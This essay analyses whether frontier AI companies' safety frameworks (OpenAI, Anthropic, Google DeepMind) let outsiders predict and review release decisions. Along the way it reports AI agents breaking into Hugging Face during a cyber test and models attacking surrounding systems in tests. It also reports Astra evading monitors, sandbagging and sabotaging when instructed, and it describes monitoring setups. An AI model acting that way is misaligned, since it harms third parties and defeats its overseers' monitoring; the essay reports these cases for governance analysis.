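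The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 edition describes the standard for High models in an appendix but leaves the Critical standard for later. A reader can therefore predict a halt but not what will end it, because OpenAI decides how demanding the Critical standard should be.

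OpenAI also rules out releasing a model whose risks it considers too great. Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the risk remaining after safeguards must be within "acceptable levels". Neither document specifies a level, so the rule comes close to a promise that OpenAI will not release a model it thinks it should not release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new edition, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse.

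Anthropic has long hesitated over cyberattacks, and its voluntary policy still has no threshold for them. In its 2024 policy, the company wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

Anthropic's treatment of weapons is the best guide to how it reasons. For a model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters that catch dangerous requests, so a reader can predict that response fairly well. Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm by individuals and small teams significantly more likely. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. It does not define a strong argument, and it admits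 that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

A weak safety argument would not automatically block a release at Anthropic, although the company promises to explain why the benefits justify the risks. It commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, and Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions.

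Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, revised that September, had thresholds called critical capability levels. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes its main provisions. Google DeepMind analysed the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and set each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. A model that could break into hardened systems unaided would probably have reached a threshold, but that depended on which paths the company had analysed. The company could then tailor safeguards to each risk. It could release a model generally only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" found the model's safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

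| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic's voluntary policy | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Largely clear, because the description fits; the finding is a "holistic judgment" | Open: no cyber threshold | Partly open: depends on the paths to harm that the company has analysed |
| Which safeguards follow? | Clear that development halts; open what the Critical standard will require | Open for cyberattacks | Open: "iterative and flexible tailoring" |
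| Does release stop without them? | Clear that it stops if risk is too high; open what is "acceptable" | Open: no automatic stop outside two situations | Clear that a company body must approve; open what is "adequate" |

Collman and his co-authors, in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out a further difficulty with the first row. When companies write that a model "reaches" a threshold, they mean that they believe it has. Tests show only the least a model can do, and a capable model may deliberately underperform on them. Even a reader who knows a model's true abilities could mispredict the company's finding.

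### How OpenAI applied its text to Astra

OpenAI faced almost exactly this case in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August. A reader of the framework could have predicted that finding, and OpenAI made it promptly.

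OpenAI's next steps were harder to predict. The framework used the word "halt", but OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development and described this as a requirement of the framework.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued so that it could test its safeguards and look for evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI paused partly because of the threshold and partly because it was tightening its research systems after a July incident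 in which its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The large run restarted on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

OpenAI can defend this course from the framework's text. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI had not determined that Astra had done so, only that it could not rule this out. The framework also allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company began imposing stricter controls at once. The first argument fits poorly with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having reached a threshold when in doubt.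 The second is stronger, although outsiders did not learn what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve until *Path to Astra* was published. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing such attacks and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

Continuing some work may have been sensible, since OpenAI prioritized safety research when it moved projects to more secure systems. But a competitor or employee who relied on the word "halt" in July would have expected all work to stop.

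The evidence for release was substantial. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

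Some evidence was unfavourable. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model with High or Critical abilities turns out to be able to undermine safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI responded that it relies mainly on the model's good behaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer, and that Astra had evaded monitors largely when instructed to.

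That may well be a good answer, but nobody could have worked out from the framework whether a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent was high enough, even as one layer among several, or whether problems with the monitors should have delayed the launch. OpenAI could have cited the same text to justify launching later.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was writing a new Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release, according to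 its *Managing frontier AI risk*. These steps make the procedure easier to predict, though the result still depends on judgment.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI and its critics drew opposite conclusions from one row of the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High cyber ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from acting against its developers' intentions. It argued that the framework required these safeguards and that OpenAI had therefore also broken California's SB 53.

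OpenAI replied that the requirement was meant for models that combine High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and denied breaking the law.

In the risk column of the disputed row, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to manage every other risk. In the safeguards column, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company but does not mention autonomy.

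The critics took the safeguards column literally. OpenAI read it in light of its purpose. On that reading, if the danger arises only when a model is also autonomous, other models don't need the safeguards. Lawyers use both methods, and neither reading is absurd. The critics' reading is more natural, because the column that imposes the duty contains no condition. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy gives them some support, since it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High abilities in any tracked area. But that entry could also be read as applying only to autonomous models.

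OpenAI's reading makes the rule harder to apply in advance. The company placed long-range autonomy among its "research categories", which cover abilities that either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or do not cause harm directly. The framework has no High or Critical threshold for these categories. A reader who accepted OpenAI's interpretation would need to predict how the company would judge an ability without a published threshold.

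Under *Sunday Times*, a reader need only be able to foresee the risk of an unwelcome interpretation, and an adviser could have warned in January that OpenAI might take the narrower view. But one sentence on whether autonomy was a condition would have removed the ambiguity, which did not come from the difficulty of the science.

### What the scores across twelve companies measure

Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they weighted and grouped into four dimensions. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, along with the passages that supported the score, their reasons, and a suggestion for improvement. Readers can therefore check each score against the company's own words.

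The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. It was 54 per cent overall, three times the median.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting tolerable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
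| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding, challenging and auditing | 20% | 75% |

Risk analysis and evaluation matters most for foreseeability, but its highest score was lower than that of any other area. The study's criteria include stating a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, in terms of how likely and how severe a harm is. Every company scored below 25 per cent on this. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and OpenAI's rule on release has the same gap. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate". This vagueness led the researchers to doubt whether outsiders could predict a company's decisions.

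Even the highest score may be low partly because the science is unfinished. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while good risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that nobody has finished developing.

Scoring documents has other limits, several of which the study acknowledges. A company may do more or less than it has written. The study assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scores involve subjective judgment. They also do not directly measure predictability. A framework could gain points for naming a risk officer and an audit process and still leave a reader unable to predict a release decision, while a short document with one strict rule would score badly even though it made the company's decision easy to predict. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance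 Framework, so they do not apply to the current texts.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has tried harder than most to define one threshold in measurable terms, the one for AI that automates AI research. Such AI could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to automation.

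To classify an acceleration as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI abilities improve. It compares that rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI gave such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

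Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This is a much stricter test than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

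Anthropic reworded the threshold twice in 2026. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count as meeting the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the help from AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

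In November 2026, days after METR published its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Three months earlier, it had said publicly that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of two.

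Both statements can be true, and the policy clearly allowed Anthropic to rely on expectation. This has an advantage for safety, since waiting until a doubling shows up in the data could mean waiting too long. But the policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic must look or how confident it must be. A company that believes in rapid progress could expect an eventual doubling almost as soon as it writes the threshold. Anthropic could have made the same announcement much earlier or later, depending on whether it looked three years ahead or three months. A reader could have predicted the kind of reasoning Anthropic used in November, but could hardly have predicted when Anthropic would use it.

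Some of the consequences are fairly concrete. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, regular tests of how its models behave, and central records of all critical development work, which AI will search for signs of trouble. But it does not commit to stopping, and its commitments to delay apply only if it has enough evidence about its competitors, which it warns it will often lack.

The announcement also exposed a gap in the definitions. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and its commitments to delay depend on that label. But one of the two ways to meet the threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than the ability of any particular model. The policy is unclear on whether Anthropic's current models would count as highly capable if the company met the threshold because of models that do not yet exist. The commitment that applies when Anthropic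 is ahead of its competitors does extend to a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", but the policy does not define "imminently".

### The case against precise thresholds

Companies can reasonably reply to these complaints that a precise threshold may turn out to be wrong or soon become obsolete. Anthropic has been trying to set such thresholds the longest. Under its first policy, in 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards. It also dropped a rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin, because the science could not support an exact figure, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. By 2026 it considered lists of required controls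 for future models "overly rigid". When it announced that year's rewrite, it cited more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

In a recent example of the problem, the Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether an AI can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. If a framework had set a pass mark on the original test, a major decision would have depended on a result that OpenAI no longer trusted.

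Collman and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to publish numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, together with the level at which they would stop. They think a company should put a number on its uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess", and then update it. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it stop. But a company estimating the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster has much less to go on than spacecraft engineers, who can test parts and study past failures. It would also be judging its own compliance. Even so, a rough published ceiling would let outsiders compare one release with the next, which they cannot do with "acceptable levels".

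The *Sunday Times* standard requires only reasonable predictability, which is less demanding than the companies' reply or the proposal for numbers might suggest. A company can meet it without committing to an exam score in advance. OpenAI's description of Critical cyber ability contains no numbers, yet it gave readers a good idea of what the company would conclude about Astra.

The need for flexibility explains much less of the vagueness about what a company will do once it reaches a threshold. OpenAI did not need to forecast the future of AI to write that "halt" permits small experiments under stricter security. Anthropic could limit "expect" to, say, the following year, and change the period later if it proved unsuitable. It could also state whether a finding about future models means that its current ones count as highly capable. Each company can make these choices about its own conduct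 before it knows how capable its next model will be.

How much safety is enough for release is harder to define, and some vagueness is probably unavoidable. As the European Court recognised, practice can give vague wording a meaning. A company could build such a practice by publishing each close decision with the evidence that settled it, and by explaining any later departure. OpenAI's account of Astra is a start, because it shows what the company accepted as sufficient for its first Critical model. Its usefulness for predicting the decision on the next one depends on how much of the old wording OpenAI keeps in the new framework.

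## Discretion: who interprets, waives and rewrites the rules

OpenAI itself decided what "halt" meant for Astra, and Anthropic decided how far ahead to look when it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Besides interpreting their frameworks, these companies keep the power to choose who approves a release, to let their competitors' behaviour affect what they must do, and to rewrite the frameworks. Limiting one of these powers achieves little if the company can reach the same result with another.

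### Interpretation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same person proposes changes to the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. A government would normally divide these jobs among several offices.

Anthropic offsets this concentration a little. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, complaints about the officer go to at least one board member, and the board receives quarterly updates. These arrangements help more with a plain breach than with a generous reading of a vague clause, because the officer's reading largely determines whether there was a breach. Anthropic does not promise to publish these readings.

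Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and the company later replaced them with tests it considered better. In a 2024 self-review, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The new tests may well have been an improvement, but the company had chosen the reading that let it make the change without an amendment.

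A more important case arose in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's announcement about automated research with the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the announcement and the card can both be true. But Anthropic's commitments to delay, and its duty to obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, depend on whether it concludes that a model is "highly capable". Anthropic can therefore keep them from applying to a current model by making a judgment that it admits is uncertain.

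At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the Preparedness Framework. The group also decides when a model near the Critical level needs deeper testing, and it may ask independent experts for an opinion but is not required to. OpenAI describes the safeguards in the framework's appendix as illustrations rather than a definitive checklist. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company itself decided whether its rule on misalignment safeguards had an unwritten condition.

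In 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor Meta made clear who approved a release. Outsiders therefore had trouble identifying who interpreted each company's framework, because whoever approves a release also decides what the framework's words mean.

### Approval

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

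A Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Trust only if the decision to go ahead depends to a major extent on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. This argument deserves a stronger check because a company could use it to justify almost any release as long as a rival was equally careless. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on this argument, it must also discuss how its competitors compare, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

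The check has two gaps. First, Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", so the question probably falls to the officer who interprets the policy and shares responsibility for the decision. Second, the board and the Trust approve Risk Reports, not launches, and the models a report must cover are mostly ones Anthropic has already released. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rule on board approval does not mention such analyses. The directors could intervene earlier, but the policy does not require them to.

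OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions, but the company's leadership decides whether to accept its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which is a reasonable aim for a business but an odd instruction for safety advisers. The company records the group's reasoning, lets employees request a summary, and publishes its own reasons for major releases, but those reasons may not show whether executives followed the group's advice.

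An advisory group also depends on the people who gather its evidence, and management decides how to organise them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their competitors' conduct change their own obligations, but in opposite directions. OpenAI starts from a duty to have adequate safeguards, but may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. Under conditions set in its April 2025 framework update, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective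 than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than they had to be, and the duty to announce the change is especially useful. But a promise to keep stronger safeguards than a competitor means little if that competitor has almost none. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this publicly, so a competitor's carelessness could influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

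By default, Anthropic is free to go ahead, but its competitors' conduct can restrict that freedom. It commits to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments for their safety. Its commitment is weaker if a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It then promises a significant effort to match that protection, but not necessarily a delay.

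The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, as will often happen. On paper, OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it can relax them only if it confirms that a rival has changed the situation, while Anthropic may choose to proceed, because it is restricted only if it has clear or strong evidence that one of its scenarios applies.

### Anthropic's amendments

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. An amendment therefore needs more approval than most releases do, and far more than an interpretation does. This sensibly protects the text, but it also gives the officer a reason to interpret a clause loosely before asking the board to change it.

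The policy's change log lists nine versions, and Anthropic does not appear to have issued another by early December 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First policy | Set the original limits |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests and less detailed safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Mostly wider |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
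| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop as many kinds of insider | Wider |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to keep risk acceptable; new Risk Reports and safety roadmaps | Wider on decisions, narrower on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded research threshold; explicit freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust may request external reviews and must approve reviewers | Narrower |
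| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons; new rules on updates between reports | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see full reports; duty to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Some early changes followed lapses. When Anthropic published version 2.0, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by doubling the interval between rounds from three months to six. It had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required, and it dropped the fixed margin. The third lapse involved an ambiguous rule on autonomy tests, which it clarified. It left the rule unchanged only for the fourth lapse, in which some tests had not drawn out a model's full ability, and promised to track the problem better.

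Anthropic justified these changes by saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize testing often over testing well. A company can discover this kind of problem only by trying a rule, but the new rule was also easier to follow.

Version 2.2 is harder to judge. It concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger protections Anthropic planned for models that could help people who have basic training make weapons. The security protections had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff influenced by a very capable government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections.

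Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that these people were more likely to trick their way past the filters than to obtain a stolen copy. By this reasoning, the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic published a redline showing the edit. But the company mentioned no new discovery on which the argument depended, and it could presumably have made the same argument months earlier. It also did not state in its change log whether its security already met the older standard.

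Anthropic had removed another obligation in version 2.1, seven weeks before the same release. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed fourth-level tests by the time it developed a third-level model. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards.

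### The end of the unilateral promise

Through all these changes, Anthropic kept its central commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises to follow the recommendations only in the competitive situations described above.

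Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Admitting this in advance has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise under pressure serves the public better by withdrawing it openly than by keeping it on its website until the pressure comes.

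The case against the change is that the old promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave it up before that happened. If every company waits for evidence that its competitors are careful, none has to go first. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors itself, so others can rarely show that it is wrong about whether a commitment applies.

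Anthropic's chief executive has a theory that is in tension with the rewrite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread in a "Race to the Top", because recruits and customers favour the company that adopts them and rivals then follow. OpenAI lends this some support in its 2025 framework, where it acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. If practices spread in this way, a unilateral promise to stop may do more good than the collective-action argument implies. But a company gives up little by adopting a competitor's type of report, whereas it could lose its place in the market by matching a promise to stop, so the spread of reports is weak evidence that restraint would spread too.

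*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was no longer bound by its old promise, but version 3.1 of its framework made explicit that it could pause whenever it thought fit. Discretion can therefore produce more caution than the text requires, but it also leaves the company free to end the pause. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, employees and competitors cannot rely on them as they could on formal commitments.

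### OpenAI's rewrite and the release of Astra

The strictest rule in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is the halt for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached that level. It did not promise an update, but readers had reason to think they would see the new rules first.

Eleven days after its first warning about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, saying that the progress it expected required an approach that went beyond the current one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model responsible for the break-in because it had underestimated what the model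 could do.

OpenAI's new practices were stricter. It began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Automated detectors check each piece of text for signs of trouble as the model produces it, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also reported that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

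When OpenAI released Astra in September, it restricted access to the model's strongest abilities. It admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had not yet released the expected update to its April 2025 framework when it announced Astra's Critical rating, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needed while Astra was waiting for release, and then judged that Astra met that standard.

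OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In November it described its safeguards at each stage, from research through internal use to public release, but as an account of its practice and not as a new edition of the framework. Readers therefore have to combine the 2025 text with a series of announcements to work out the current rules. Until the rewrite is ready, OpenAI could add dated notes of what has changed to the framework, as it did when it revised Astra's system card in September (OpenAI, 2026).

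### Learning, or escape from a constraint?

A company may amend a framework because it has learned that a rule was mistaken, because the rule is about to block something it wants to do, or for both reasons. Outsiders cannot see its motives, but they can check when it made the change, whether the change tightened or loosened the rule, how much notice it gave and what reasons it offered.

The timing of a rewrite proves little by itself, because a company learns most about a threshold as its models approach it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold with version 3.0. Once the threshold was crossed, the old policy mainly required Anthropic to explain in writing the risk of misaligned models and how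 it had reduced that risk. Anthropic had just voluntarily published a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the timing less suspicious. But its promise to keep risks acceptable would have been much harder to fulfil for later models, so the rewrite may still have removed a constraint before it became serious.

The direction of several changes is more informative than that of one, because a company that is honestly learning should sometimes find that a rule was too lax. Anthropic did add thresholds in 2024 and 2025, but since May 2025 it has mostly loosened what it must do about a dangerous model and tightened what it must disclose or let others examine. It might have done this because it learned how hard it is to specify safeguards in advance, or because it found disclosure less burdensome than delay. OpenAI's changes of August 2026 fit the learning explanation better, since they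 made its own work slower and more expensive. It is still unclear whether its standard for releasing a Critical model fits too, because there was no earlier version to compare it with.

A good reason for changing a rule identifies something the company has learned since writing it. OpenAI could point to a break-in that its monitoring had missed, and Anthropic could point to a year of rushed tests. Anthropic justified version 2.2 with a sound enough argument about how theft relates to misuse, but did not cite anything that had changed. It defended version 3.0 partly from experience and partly with a prediction about its competitors that nobody could yet check.

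Advance notice of changes would help most, but neither company promises it. If Anthropic had published its argument about insiders six months before Claude Opus 4, few people would have suspected that the launch motivated it. California now requires developers to justify material changes to their legally required frameworks, but a justification published with the change or afterward gives critics no time to object before the change takes effect.

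Anthropic is better at recording what became of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording of a goal to build an internal system for defeating its own weapons filters. The system had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, recorded that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, and described how it made the comparison. An outsider can see from this whether the company reached the goal or lowered it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on amendments to the policy itself since the previous report, which at least puts them next to the decisions they might affect.

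Neither company says what the old rule would have required for the model it is about to release, which is the most revealing information about a looser rule. Readers could then see whether the model would have failed the old rule and, if so, decide whether the new reasons justify the difference. A company could also apply looser rules only to models it has not yet begun to train, with an exception for emergencies that it explains in public. Stricter rules could take effect at once.

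## Outside review: evaluators, trustees and courts

OpenAI and Anthropic interpret and amend their own frameworks, so it matters whether anyone outside management can examine their decisions. Under the legal tests, a reviewer must be independent of the decision-maker, see the evidence, have a standard to judge the decision by, and have the power to remedy a decision that falls short. *Al-Nashif* required an independent body with access to the reasons and evidence, and *Gillan* showed how little a reviewer can do without a standard. Article 13 of the European Convention adds a right to an effective remedy.

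A reviewer who cannot give orders may still help. *Leander v. Sweden* (1987) concerned a man who lost a job at a naval museum because of secret information the police held about him. The European Court of Human Rights noted that Sweden's ombudsman could not issue binding decisions but that officials usually followed his opinions. It held that several imperfect remedies could together be enough. Frontier AI companies also face several imperfect reviewers.

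| Reviewer | Independence | Evidence | Standard | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | No financial interest; trustees approve the choice | The report, almost unredacted | Quality of the report's reasoning | Can publish criticism |
| Outside assessors working inside OpenAI | OpenAI approves staff and controls access | Selected models and records | Broad questions agreed with OpenAI | Can publish, and complain to a board committee |
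| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No financial stake | Risk Reports and briefings | Nothing specific | Can block some Risk Reports and request outside reviews |
| A court | Strong | Can compel disclosure | Whatever the law supplies | Can order changes and penalties |

### Reviews under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits evidence that readers need to judge its conclusions. Requiring both makes some sense, because anyone can review a report that includes that evidence, and a less capable model is presumably less dangerous. But in November 2026 Anthropic did not consider even its newest model highly capable, so the duty may not yet have applied to any of its reports.

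Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review even when these conditions do not hold. Such a review may be private, so the trustees could learn of a problem that the public never hears about.

Under strict selection rules, reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must have reasons to be candid, so a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These individuals also may not be related to Anthropic staff, romantically involved with them or living with them, which is a sensible precaution in a field as small as AI safety. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

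Reviewers see the whole report except passages Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though different reviewers may take different sections. They have no right to the data behind the report, but Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the strength of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like.

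For now, outside reviewers mostly comment on decisions Anthropic has already made. They receive a report after management has approved it and within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. The company writes that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

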